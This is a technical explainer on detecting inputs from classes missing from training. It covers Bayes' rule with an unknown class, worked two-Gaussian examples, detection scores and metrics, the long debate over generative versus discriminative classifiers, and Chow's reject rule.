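# Detecting inputs from unseen classes with discriminative and generative classifiers

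## Why classes missing from training are a problem for any classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed list of classes. Its designers train it on labelled examples of those classes and usually test it on more examples of the same classes. In use, however, it often receives inputs that belong to none of them. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, gives the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies. Because the classifier has only food labels, it labels each selfie as some dish. The same behaviour is dangerous in a self-driving car, where the safe response to an unfamiliar object is to warn the driver and hand over control.

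A known class is a class with labelled examples in the training data. An unknown class has no examples there but may still appear when the classifier is used. Most classifiers rely on the closed-set assumption that every input belongs to a known class. In the university lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) gives the example of a model trained on cats and dogs, with the implicit assumption that the world contains nothing else. Adding more classes to the training data reduces the problem but does not remove it. Researchers on the *Open Vision* project at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs (UCCS) pointed out that even after sampling tens of thousands of classes, it is still impossible to sample everything that falls outside them.

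Classes missing from training are a problem even for a classifier with perfect estimates of everything that can be learned from its training data, so poor training is not the cause. A few lines of probability are enough to see why.

### Two kinds of classifier and what their outputs add up to

A discriminative classifier is a model trained to give p(y|x), the probability of class y given the input x. Most neural-network classifiers are of this kind. The network first turns the input into an internal representation, whose numbers researchers call features, and from the features it computes one score per known class, the logit. The softmax function then converts the K logits f₁(x), …, f_K(x) into probabilities:

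p(y=k|x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)), where j runs over the K known classes.

A generative classifier models p(x|y), the distribution of inputs within each class: how cat pictures vary, and separately how dog pictures vary. To classify an input it combines these densities with the class frequencies p(y) by Bayes' rule:

p(y=k|x) = p(x|k)p(k) / Σⱼ p(x|j)p(j), where j runs over the same K classes.

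In both formulas, the denominator is the sum of the K possible numerators, so the outputs for the known classes add up to one for any input x. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a cat–dog classifier shown a photograph of an aeroplane. The classifier has to divide all of its probability between cat and dog, and if the aeroplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs, one class can get far more than the other. Bendale and Boult (2016), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, argue that this forced choice is why deep networks give high confidence to images no person would put in any class.

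The two formulas can be the same function. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) analyzes Gaussian classes with equal frequencies and a shared covariance matrix, for which Bayes' rule becomes a softmax over logits.

Generative and discriminative classifiers differ in whether they estimate the input density p(x), the denominator in Bayes' rule. This density measures how concentrated the training distribution is around x, regardless of class. A discriminative classifier never estimates p(x), and *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* (2024) gives this as the reason that density-based detection is not straightforward with ordinary supervised networks. A generative classifier does compute p(x), but then divides by it, so the class probabilities don't reflect how large it was. If every class density at x were a billion times smaller,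 the class probabilities would be the same.

### What an unknown class adds to Bayes' rule

Suppose that a share π of the inputs in use come from an unknown class, and that these inputs have density q(x). The other 1−π come from the known classes and follow p(x) as before. Inputs near x then arise in two ways, with weights πq(x) and (1−π)p(x), and Bayes' rule gives

P(unknown|x) = πq(x) / (πq(x) + (1−π)p(x)).

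Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, derive the same expression in the form 1 / (1 + (1−π)/(π·LR)), where LR is the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x). The probability that x is unknown rises with this ratio, so it depends on how common unknown inputs are around x relative to known ones, and neither density alone determines it. The corrected probability of known class k is the old p(y=k|x) multiplied by 1 − P(unknown|x). The closed-set output is therefore still valid as the probability of each known class, given that the input belongs to one of them.

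The training data are sampled from p, so with enough of them a good model can estimate p(x) and p(y|x) very closely. But they contain no samples from q and no information about how often such samples will appear, so every choice of π and q fits the training data equally well.

Geng, Huang and Chen (2018) write in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* that "neither discriminative nor generative models can directly address UUCs existing in open space" unless the modeller adds some constraint. Open space is the region far from the training data, and UUCs are "unknown unknown classes", which have no training examples and no side-information, such as a written description. The survey distinguishes these from "known unknown classes", where the training set includes labelled negatives such as background images, and from "unknown known classes", which have a description but no training examples.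 Geng and colleagues credit this conclusion to Scheirer, Jain and Boult (2014), who proposed in *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* that the probability of belonging to a class must fall as an input moves away from known data.

In terms of the formula, a constraint of this sort amounts to an assumption about q, and sometimes about π. The formula also covers a case that the survey's wording leaves out: an unknown class can lie in the middle of the region that the known classes occupy, rather than in open space. The problem is worse in that case.

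### An example with two known classes

Suppose the inputs are single numbers and the two known classes are equally common, with the left class distributed as N(−2, 1) and the right class as N(2, 1). For an input x from one of these classes, the probability that it belongs to the right class is 1/(1 + e^(−4x)). Suppose also that one input in ten comes from an unknown class (π = 0.1). This class may be wide, uniform on [−50, 50], or narrow, N(2.5, 0.1²).

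| Input x | Probability of right class | Input density p(x) | P(unknown), wide class | P(unknown), narrow class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.054 | 2% | practically 0 |
| 2.5 | 0.99995 | 0.176 | 0.6% | 72% |
| 10 | 1 − 4×10⁻¹⁸ | 2.5×10⁻¹⁵ | practically 100% | practically 0 |

The input at 10 lies eight standard deviations from the nearest class centre, yet the classifier assigns it to the right-hand class with more certainty than it gives to an input at that centre. A threshold on the posterior (the class probability given x) would therefore accept the input, while a threshold on the density p(x) would reject it.

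At 2.5, the class probability is close to one and the density is close to its maximum of about 0.2, so neither quantity indicates an unknown class. But the correct probability of "unknown" depends on the unknown class. It is 0.6% in one world and 72% in the other, although the training data are identical in both. It also depends on π. If one input in a hundred is unknown instead of one in ten, the 72% drops to 19%.

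In the bottom right cell, the narrow class is the only unknown one. An input at 10 then almost surely comes from a known class, because the narrow class produces such inputs even more rarely than the known classes do. Flagging an input at 10 for its low density therefore also assumes that unknown inputs spread widely. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) makes this assumption explicit by showing that using p(x) as a score is equivalent to using the best possible discriminator between known inputs and uniform noise. The assumption fails badly in a toy case from *FLatS* (2023), where the known density is higher at 0 than at 1, but q(x)/p(x) is 10 at 0 and 10·e^(−49.5) at 1, so an input at 0 is much more likely to be unknown.

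### Open-set recognition and its neighbours

Several tasks in the literature look much alike, and a score that suits one can be wrong for another.

Open-set recognition means classifying inputs from known classes while rejecting inputs from unknown ones. Geng and colleagues trace its formal statement to a 2013 paper by Scheirer and colleagues, who added open space risk to the usual training error. This term measures how much of the space far from training data a classifier assigns to known classes. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input comes from a distribution other than the training one. Yang and colleagues regard the two as the same problem in classification, studied with different conventions. Open-set researchers usually split one dataset by class, for instance treating six of MNIST's ten handwritten digits as known and the other four as unknown. OOD researchers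 treat one whole dataset as known and another as unknown, for instance CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) as known and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) as unknown. Open-set work also discourages extra training data, which many OOD methods depend on.

Anomaly detection treats all the known data as one normal class and looks for departures from it. A low p(x) is a reasonable criterion for this, as Zhang and Wischik say, because whether an input is anomalous depends only on p. But an input from another source need not be an anomaly. In the two-Gaussian example, the input at 2.5 is never anomalous, even when it probably comes from an unknown class. The input at 10 is anomalous whichever unknown class exists, even when it almost surely belongs to a known class.

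Rejection for ambiguity is the oldest of these ideas in machine classification and the easiest to confuse with the others. A classifier with a reject option rejects an input when its most probable class is not probable enough. Geng and colleagues point out that this still assumes a closed set, since the aim is to avoid mistaking one known class for another. At x = 0 the two known classes are equally probable, so such a classifier should reject the input, even though it is only 2% likely to be unknown if the unknown class is wide. At x = 10 the classifier would assign the input to a known class with high confidence.

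Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, set out the optimal score for each task in common notation. The best rule for declining risky predictions thresholds the expected loss at x, while the best rule for OOD detection thresholds q(x)/p(x), which does not involve the loss. They also compared fourteen methods of estimating uncertainty on datasets in which several people had labelled each image. The ranking changed from task to task, and some methods ranked first by one criterion and last by another. A method's success at spotting a classifier's likely mistakes is therefore weak evidence that it will spot unknown classes.

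### Scores, thresholds and two measures of success

A detector computes a detection score for each input and compares it with a threshold to accept or reject the input. Li and colleagues sort the scores derived from ordinary classifiers into two families, logit-based and feature-based. Logit-based scores include the largest softmax probability, which is simple but still among the most competitive. Feature-based scores include the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average, scaled by how much the features vary. With a density model, the score can be p(x), the probability density the model assigns to the input.

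Papers differ on whether a high score means an input is familiar or strange. If high means familiar, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random known input scores higher than a random unknown one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. FPR95 is the share of unknown inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known ones, so lower is better.

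If q were available, the best score would be the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x). By the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933), among all detectors that wrongly reject the same share of known inputs, the one that thresholds this ratio catches the most unknown ones. This holds at every threshold, so the ratio also has the highest possible AUROC. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) adds that p(x) alone ranks inputs just as well when the unknown ones are uniformly distributed, since q is then a constant. The unknown inputs must be uniform in the space where p is defined, and images that spread evenly over a network's features would not spread evenly over pixel values.

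The two-Gaussian example shows how much the choice matters. The figures below are calculated directly from the distributions, ignoring computer rounding.

| Score | AUROC, wide class | FPR95, wide class | AUROC, narrow class | FPR95, narrow class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest class probability | 0.04 | 99% | 0.31 | 100% |
| Input density p(x) | 0.97 | 7% | 0.38 | 100% |
| Ratio p(x)/q(x) | 0.97 | 7% | 0.97 | 16% |

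The largest class probability does far worse than guessing against the wide class, because it grows with distance from zero and nearly all the unknown inputs are further from zero than the known ones. Density does very well against the wide class, but it also falls below 0.5 against the narrow class, because only about 38% of known inputs lie in denser regions than a typical unknown one. The ratio does well in both cases, but it can't be computed from the training data.

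Both measures also leave out π, which can make a detector look better than it is. For example, with its threshold at the 95% mark, the density score against the wide class rejects 93% of unknown inputs and 5% of known ones. About a third of its rejections are mistakes if 10% of inputs are unknown, rising to about five in six if only 1% are unknown.

### New classes, changed appearances and degrees of resemblance

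The formula for P(unknown|x) assumes that known classes look the same in use as in training, but often they do not. Covariate shift is a change in how known classes look, as when a classifier trained on photographs of dogs receives drawings of dogs. Semantic shift is the appearance of a new class. Yang and colleagues argue that detection should target semantic shift in most applications, because a classifier should still label drawn dogs correctly but has no correct label to give a new class. They allow exceptions, such as some medical imaging, where designers want predictions only on inputs that closely match the training data. Valdenegro-Toro uses a stricter definition and counts dogs of breeds missing from the training set as out of distribution. The choice of definition affects how to interpret a density score, because p(x) can be low for both a drawn dog and a new animal.

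Researchers also call unknown inputs near OOD if they resemble the known classes and far OOD if they plainly differ from them. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, Valdenegro-Toro lists CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs in other classes, as near OOD, and MNIST digits or pictures of textures as far OOD.

The number of missing classes does not capture this. Geng and colleagues define the openness of a recognition problem as 1 − √(2T/(T+E)), where T is the number of classes in training and E the number in testing. Their definition amends an earlier formula that could give negative values. Training on six digits and testing on all ten gives an openness of 0.13. The two-Gaussian problem has T = 2 and E = 3, so its openness is 0.11 whether the unknown class is wide or narrow, although the density score has an AUROC of 0.97 in one case and 0.38 in the other.

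Valdenegro-Toro describes far OOD inputs as very easy to detect. This seems too generous as a general claim, since x = 10 in the example is very far out and is still accepted based on its class probability. His own demonstration shows a milder form of the same problem. He trained a network on MNIST digits and tested it on Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing. His score was the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is high when they spread evenly over the classes. The AUROC was 0.97, but some items of clothing got very low entropy and some malformed digits got high entropy.

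A score can fail almost completely to detect inputs from an unseen class that resembles a training class. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks) and then gave it pictures of dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. A network trained with labels for both dogs and cats can tell them apart fairly easily, but this one needed only the features that distinguish cats from trucks and aeroplanes, and dogs share most of those features.

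## The debate between generative and discriminative classifiers on known classes

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have disagreed since at least 1975 about whether generative or discriminative classifiers make fewer mistakes, almost always meaning mistakes on inputs from known classes. The disagreement still matters for detecting inputs from unknown classes. A generative classifier learns how inputs are distributed, which might help detect such inputs, but few people would accept a detector that came with a much worse classifier.

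### The case for modelling only the class

In *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Ng and Jordan (2001) describe a widely held belief that discriminative classifiers are almost always preferable. One reason they quote is Vladimir Vapnik's principle, from his 1998 book *Statistical Learning Theory*, that one should solve the classification problem directly and "never solve a more general problem as an intermediate step".

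Estimating p(x|y), the density of each class, is a more general problem than estimating p(y|x). Bayes' rule gives p(y|x) from the class densities and class frequencies, but p(y|x) is not enough to recover the densities. The densities therefore contain information that is unnecessary for classification, and estimating it uses up data.

Counting parameters gives a rough idea of how much more a generative model has to estimate than a discriminative one. For two Gaussian classes with n input variables and a shared covariance matrix, the log-odds are a weighted sum of the variables plus a constant, so a discriminative model has n + 1 parameters. A generative model needs two means, a covariance matrix and a class frequency, or 2n + n(n+1)/2 + 1 parameters. With 100 variables, the discriminative model has 101 parameters and the generative model has 5,251.

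A generative classifier may also assume the wrong model. If it models each class as Gaussian and the classes are not, it may put the boundary between them in the wrong place to fit the overall shape of the data better. A discriminative classifier makes no assumption about that shape.

Vapnik's principle is advice rather than a theorem, though, and it is good advice when the intermediate step uses up data without improving the classifier. Efron's comparison covers a case where that step improves the classifier considerably.

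### Efron's comparison when the generative model is correct

Bradley Efron compared two linear classifiers in 1975. The generative classifier, normal discriminant analysis (usually called linear discriminant analysis, or LDA), fits a Gaussian to each class, with a shared covariance matrix, and applies Bayes' rule. Logistic regression, the discriminative classifier, fits the weights of the log-odds directly. Efron assumed that the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance matrix, so both methods approach the best possible boundary as the amount of training data grows.

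LDA and logistic regression differ in how quickly their error rates approach the lowest achievable one. Lee and Wang, in *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?*, restate Efron's measure of this difference, relative efficiency, and apply it to newer methods. A classifier's excess error is its error rate minus the lowest achievable one. For both LDA and logistic regression, it shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. The relative efficiency of logistic regression is the excess error of LDA divided by that of logistic regression, in the limit of large m. An efficiency of 0.5 means that logistic regression needs twice as many examples to do as well as LDA.

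The table gives this efficiency for equally common classes, along with the figures that Lee and Wang derived for the support vector machine (SVM) and for boosting. An SVM finds the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, and boosting repeatedly reweights the examples it gets wrong.

| Distance between class means, in standard deviations | Lowest possible error | Logistic regression | SVM | Boosting |
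|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 0.995 | 0.872 | 0.974 |
| 2 | 15.9% | 0.899 | 0.762 | 0.736 |
| 3 | 6.7% | 0.641 | 0.541 | 0.343 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.343 | 0.290 | 0.092 |

The two known classes in the earlier example, N(−2, 1) and N(2, 1), are four standard deviations apart. On that problem, logistic regression needs about 2.9 times as many examples as LDA.

The gap widens as the classes move apart because logistic regression learns mostly from examples near the boundary. It weights each example by p(1−p), where p is the probability of one of the classes. In the two-Gaussian problem, this weight is 0.25 at the boundary and about 0.0003 at a class centre. When the classes are far apart, hardly any examples fall near the boundary. LDA uses every example, wherever it lies, to estimate the class means.

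The SVM fits Vapnik's approach because it estimates no probabilities, but here it does worse than logistic regression. Skipping the probabilities does not always hurt performance, though, since a variant of the SVM with a squared penalty reaches 0.678 at a distance of three, slightly better than logistic regression. Lee and Wang also ran simulations with five variables and between 50 and 1,000 examples, and the methods ranked in the order that the large-sample theory predicts.

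All of this depends on the Gaussian assumption. If it holds, a generative classifier with enough training data is at least as accurate as a discriminative one. Efron's setting therefore leaves out the main risk that discriminative classifiers avoid, which is that the assumed distribution is wrong.

### Ng and Jordan's two regimes

Ng and Jordan dropped the assumption that the generative model is correct. They compared logistic regression with naive Bayes, a generative classifier that treats the input variables as independent within each class. A naive Bayes spam filter, for example, estimates how often each word occurs in spam and in ordinary mail, then multiplies the results for each class. With yes-or-no variables, both methods compute the log-odds as a weighted sum of the variables, so they can produce the same boundaries and differ only in how they choose the weights.

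With unlimited data, logistic regression does at least as well as naive Bayes. The formal analysis covers a version of logistic regression that minimises training mistakes directly, and this version converges to the best linear classifier. Naive Bayes also produces a linear classifier, so it can't do better, and it may do worse if its independence assumption is false.

Naive Bayes can be more accurate than logistic regression when training data is limited. Logistic regression needs a number of examples proportional to n, the number of variables, to get close to the error it would reach with unlimited data. Naive Bayes may need only a number proportional to log n to get close to its own. Going from a thousand variables to a million multiplies n by 1,000 but only doubles log n.

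The logarithm comes from the way naive Bayes estimates its parameters. It has about 2n probabilities to estimate, each from a simple count. By the Chernoff bound, a standard result on how far averages stray, the chance that one estimate is wrong by more than ε after m examples is at most 2·exp(−cε²m), where c depends on how common the rarer class is. The chance that any of the 2n estimates is wrong by that much is then at most 4n·exp(−cε²m). To keep this below a chosen level δ, it is enough to have

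m = log(4n/δ) / (cε²).

Accurate estimates do not guarantee accurate classifications. The log-odds are a sum of n terms, each slightly wrong, so the total error can grow with n. The classifications remain accurate only if the true sum also grows with n and is rarely close to zero. Ng and Jordan show that this condition holds when a fixed fraction of the variables carry information about the class and the variables are independent within each class, or not too strongly dependent. Their argument gives no guarantee if, for example, only ten variables out of a million carry such information.

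They then tested the prediction on 15 small public datasets, averaging over 1,000 random splits of each into training and test data. Naive Bayes was usually more accurate with little training data, and logistic regression usually matched or overtook it as the training data grew. In a few cases logistic regression remained less accurate, mostly on datasets too small to show how the two compare with plenty of data.

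This result is compatible with Efron's, which showed no such difference in speed, because the two rest on different assumptions. Efron's LDA estimates a full covariance matrix and must invert it to get its weights, but with fewer than about n examples the estimate is singular and can't be inverted. LDA therefore can't learn from log n examples. Naive Bayes can, because it assumes that features are uncorrelated within each class, though that assumption may make it less accurate with more examples.

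### Xue and Titterington's objection

Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, object to comparing naive Bayes with logistic regression. Naive Bayes assumes that features are independent within each class and logistic regression does not, so a difference between them may come from that assumption and have little to do with whether the classifier is generative. They added LDA with a full covariance matrix to the comparison because it also has linear log-odds but does not assume independence.

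They repeated the experiments on the same 15 datasets, eight with continuous variables and seven with discrete variables. On the continuous datasets, they saw the two regimes in all eight with LDA without correlations, which is the continuous form of naive Bayes used in the original study, and in six with LDA with a full covariance matrix. They saw the two regimes in only three of the discrete datasets.

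They also simulated 16 datasets with two variables each. When the data matched LDA's assumptions, LDA did best at every sample size. When the data were log-normal, and so strongly skewed, logistic regression was generally better, and there was no convincing sign that LDA learned faster. They conclude that no general rule favours either kind of classifier, and that the choice depends on whether one trusts one's model of p(y|x) more than one's model of p(x, y), the joint distribution of inputs and classes.

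The objection to generalising from naive Bayes is sound, but the experiments are weaker evidence against the log n result itself. The simulations used two variables, and at that size n and log n barely differ, so the simulations could not have revealed a difference. On the real datasets, Xue and Titterington plotted results only where training examples outnumbered variables, because their logistic regression was unreliable below that point. This excludes the range between log n and n examples, where the theory gives naive Bayes its clearest advantage.

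### Blending the two objectives

If each approach wins under different conditions, a mixture might do better than either. Several researchers had tried maximising a weighted sum of the two training objectives,

α·ln L_D + (1−α)·ln L_G,

where L_D is the probability of the labels given the inputs and L_G is the joint probability of inputs and labels. Setting α = 1 gives discriminative training and α = 0 gives generative training. Since p(x, y) = p(x)·p(y|x), the sum equals ln L_D plus (1−α) times the log density of the training inputs. The weight α therefore controls how much effort goes into fitting the inputs.

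In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Bishop and Lasserre (2007) objected to the weighted sum of generative and discriminative objectives because it is not the likelihood of any well-defined model. Following a suggestion by Thomas Minka, they gave the model two sets of parameters, θ for the labels and θ̃ for the inputs, so that the joint distribution is p(y|x, θ)·p(x|θ̃). A prior distribution controls how close the two sets are. Forcing them to be equal gives the ordinary generative model, while making them independent gives a discriminative model, because θ̃ then has no effect on the labels. A Gaussian prior on their difference gives models between these two extremes.

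The benefit is clearest when most of the data have no labels. Unlabelled inputs affect θ̃, which pulls θ towards itself, so they influence θ as well. A purely discriminative model does not use unlabelled inputs.

Bishop and Lasserre tested this on two classes of points in a plane, each spread out horizontally. Each class had 200 training points, only two of them labelled. They deliberately modelled the classes with circular Gaussians, which were the wrong shape. The purely generative version drew a boundary at right angles to the correct one, because circular Gaussians fitted the elongated clouds better that way. The purely discriminative version had only the four labelled points to learn from and missed the elongation. Accuracy was highest for intermediate values of α, and Bishop and Lasserre report a similar result for recognising objects in photographs when labels are scarce.

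In this small example, fitting the inputs supplied useful information, which is the advantage Efron described, but fitting them with the wrong model did damage, as Vapnik warned. The aim throughout was to classify known classes better. Joint training to detect unknown classes is a separate proposal.

### Tests with transformers on text

These early results concern linear classifiers with a few parameters per variable. *Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that Zheng and colleagues extended the theory in 2023 to more than two classes and to non-linear settings. The paper also presents a large experimental comparison with transformers, the neural networks behind modern language models.

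They compared five ways of classifying a text:

- An encoder, the discriminative method, turns the text into a vector and computes class probabilities from it.
- An autoregressive model, which predicts a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, starts from each possible label in turn and picks the label that makes the text most probable.
- A variant of the autoregressive model puts the label last and predicts it from the text.
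- A masked-language model learns to fill in hidden tokens, and classifies by filling in a hidden label.
- A text diffusion model learns to restore texts in which more and more tokens are hidden, and also classifies by restoring the label.

Kasa and colleagues trained every model from scratch, on between 128 examples and a full dataset. Their 2,835 runs covered nine datasets, seven training-set sizes, three model sizes and three random seeds.

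The outcome depended on model size. With one layer, every method performed close to chance when data were scarce, and only the encoder improved as data were added, so the two regimes did not appear. With six layers, the diffusion model was best on small training sets and the encoder overtook it on larger ones, much as Ng and Jordan would have predicted. With twelve layers, both the autoregressive and the diffusion model beat the encoder when data were scarce, and their lead shrank as the training set grew. But with plenty of data, the masked-language model did best on all nine datasets.

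That last result does not clearly support either side. A masked-language model learns to predict each token from the others, so it models more than the label but does not learn a proper density for the whole text. Kasa and colleagues call it pseudo-generative. They suggest that filling in ordinary words works as a kind of built-in pre-training, which helps a large network find a better solution. If they are right, the encoder did worse because it learned from labels alone, and an encoder with separate pre-training might not do worse. The experiments can't settle this because they excluded pre-trained models, which most people would use.

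The models also differed in robustness to missing text and in calibration. When the researchers deleted random tokens from the test texts, the twelve-layer diffusion model's score fell by a tenth after 54% of them were removed, compared with 51% for the encoder, 38% for the autoregressive model and 34% for the masked-language model. The encoder's probabilities were well calibrated at every training-set size, meaning they matched how often it was right. The masked-language model needed a lot of data to become well calibrated.

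### How a diffusion classifier decides, and how it does under shift

All the comparisons so far, except those with deleted tokens, tested classifiers on data like their training data. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested them on known classes whose inputs look different from those in training.

For images they used a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures. It takes a class label as an extra input. To classify an image x, their procedure first adds random noise ε at a randomly chosen level t:

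x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1−ᾱ_t) · ε,

where ᾱ_t goes from nearly 1 for slight noise to nearly 0 for heavy noise. The network then estimates the noise, given x_t and a candidate class y. The squared difference between its estimate ε_θ(x_t, y) and the real ε is the error for that class. The procedure repeats this for many draws of noise, averages the errors, and does the same for every other class. It picks the class with the lowest average error.

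Choosing the class with the lowest average error approximates Bayes' rule when the classes are equally common, because the average error stands in for −log p(x|y), which a diffusion model cannot compute exactly in one pass. For text, Li, Kumar and Pathak used an autoregressive model, which can compute log p(x|y) in one pass per class by summing the log probabilities of the tokens.

They used five benchmarks. In Waterbirds, most water birds appear over water and most land birds over land, so the background is a shortcut that usually gives the right answer. The test measures accuracy on the group the classifier handles worst, such as water birds over land. CelebA has the same structure, with blond hair as the class and gender as the shortcut. Camelyon has tissue slides from hospitals that are not in the training data, FMoW has satellite images from later years and different regions, and CivilComments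 has online comments that may be toxic. The table compares a standard discriminative classifier, the best of the four discriminative methods they tried, and the generative classifier. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Ordinary test, standard | Ordinary test, generative | Under shift, standard | Under shift, best discriminative | Under shift, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
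| CelebA | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

The generative classifier is the most accurate under shift on all five benchmarks, but the margins vary a lot. On CelebA it is half a point ahead of the best discriminative method. On CivilComments it is three points ahead, but its ordinary accuracy is almost 11 points lower. The Waterbirds result is partly due to a pre-trained component that compresses the images. With a simple compression method fitted only to the benchmark's own images, worst-group accuracy was 61.7%, still nearly twice the best discriminative result.

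The proposed explanation is that a discriminative classifier can stop learning too early. Once it can label most training images correctly from the background, its training error on them is close to zero, and they provide almost no signal for learning about the birds. A generative classifier must model the whole image, including the birds. Consistent with this explanation, the training signal from typical examples in CivilComments faded quickly in the discriminative model but not in the generative one. Making the discriminative networks larger did not help, and training a model on p(x) alongside p(y|x) left worst-group accuracy at about 35%, against 61% for the model of p(x|y). The benefit seems to come from modelling the inputs class by class.

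The advantage of generative classifiers depends on the data. Li, Kumar and Pathak also compared LDA with logistic regression on artificial data with one reliable variable, one shortcut and about a thousand noisy variables. When the reliable variable had little spread within each class, LDA put almost no weight on the shortcut after training on as few as 16 examples, whereas logistic regression kept using the shortcut until it was trained on thousands. When they quadrupled the reliable variable's spread, LDA did worse than logistic regression both on ordinary data and under shift.

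### The cost, and a dispute over the cause

A discriminative classifier runs its network once per image. The diffusion classifier on Waterbirds ran its network 200 times per image, using 100 noise draws for each of two classes, and the number of runs grows with the number of classes. In *Your VAR Model Is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025) measured the computation required on 100 classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Their diffusion classifier used 25 draws for every class and then 250 for the five leading ones. It needed about 415 trillion arithmetic operations per image, while ResNet-50, a common discriminative network, needed 4.1 billion. Despite using roughly 100,000 times as much computation, the diffusion classifier was slightly less accurate than ResNet-50, at 90.3% against 91.9%. The best discriminative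 network reached 94.2%.

Their own proposal replaces diffusion with a visual autoregressive model, which builds up an image from coarse to fine and computes p(x|y) directly. It rules out most classes using only the coarse version. This cut computation by a factor of 89 and lowered accuracy by about one point, but the method still needed over a thousand times as much computation as ResNet-50.

The autoregressive classifier needs less compute but was less robust. On sketches of the same classes, it scored only 34.0%, compared with 53.7% for the diffusion classifier and 45.5% for ResNet-50. Chen and colleagues infer that the robustness probably comes from training on noisy images and not from the generative objective. The results with deleted tokens support this, since the diffusion model was the most robust there and the autoregressive model did worse than the encoder. The CivilComments result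 is evidence against it, because that classifier was autoregressive and still did better under shift. Even the diffusion classifier scored below ResNet-50 on three of the five shifted image sets: a newer collection of ordinary photographs, artistic renderings, and household objects in odd positions. Each set had only about 1,000 images, so the gap of under three points on the ordinary photographs means little, but the other two gaps were over five points.

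### What accuracy on known classes leaves open

Every test described here measured accuracy on inputs from known classes. Even the tests called "out-of-distribution" involved only covariate shift, with no new classes. The diffusion classifier, as described, cannot reject inputs from new classes because it always picks the label with the lowest error.

Generative classifiers have one practical advantage in learning new classes, though someone must first notice the new class and label examples of it. Chen and colleagues split ten ImageNet classes into two groups of five. A ResNet-50 trained on one group and then the other scored 0% on the first group afterwards. Two autoregressive models, trained separately and then combined, kept 72% on the first group and reached 82% on the second.

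A generative classifier does contain an input density, and it is tempting to take high accuracy as a sign that this density is good enough to reveal unknown classes. A construction by Li, Kumar and Pathak shows why that doesn't follow. Take any generative classifier with equally common classes and replace each class density by

λ·p(x|y) + (1−λ)·p_other(x),

where p_other is any density at all and λ is above zero. Every class gains the same amount at each x, so their order stays the same and so does every decision.

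In the two-Gaussian example, let λ = 0.01 and let p_other be N(10, 1). The new classifier has the same 97.7% accuracy on known classes as the old one. But it assigns an input at 10 about 200 times the density of an input at 2, the centre of a known class, whereas the old classifier assigned the input at 10 almost no density. A test that rejects low-density inputs would therefore work with the old classifier but fail with the new one.

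Ordinary training would not produce a model this distorted, because the distortion lowers the log density of nearly every training example by 4.6. Li, Kumar and Pathak also found that accuracy rose during training as the diffusion model's error on held-out images fell, so in practice the two tend to improve together. But those held-out images all came from known classes, and a model can fit them well while assigning almost any density to other inputs.

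## The view that a discriminative classifier's own outputs can flag unknown classes

The way to detect unknown classes with the least computation is to reuse what a discriminative classifier already computes. A network produces logits for every input it classifies, so a score based on them needs no second model or retraining. Li and colleagues reject the whole approach, but even they count the simplest scores among the most competitive.

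The approach assumes that inputs from unknown classes produce weaker logits, or more evenly spread class probabilities, than inputs from known classes. This is often true, but nothing in the training data guarantees it.

### Chow's rule for ambiguous inputs

Rejecting inputs based on their class probabilities is much older than deep learning. C. K. Chow introduced the idea in a 1957 paper on character recognition, which Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, then worked out the tradeoff between errors and rejections.

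Suppose that a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs d. Let m(x) be the largest class probability at x. Answering with the most probable class then has an expected cost of 1 − m(x), and any other answer costs at least as much. Rejection is cheaper when

m(x) < 1 − d.

This rule minimizes the expected loss at each x, and therefore overall. If a mistake is ten times as bad as a rejection, d is 0.1 and the classifier should reject inputs whose largest class probability is below 0.9. In the earlier example with known classes N(−2, 1) and N(2, 1), that means rejecting everything between −0.55 and 0.55. About 7% of inputs from these classes fall there, and rejecting them reduces wrong answers from 2.3% of all inputs from these classes to 0.5%.

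The proof treats 1 − m(x) as the probability of a mistake, which is correct only under the closed-set assumption. If x may be unknown, the best rule rejects it when m(x)·(1 − P(unknown|x)) is below 1 − d. Chow's rule leaves out the factor 1 − P(unknown|x), so in the example it accepts 99% of inputs from the wide unknown class.

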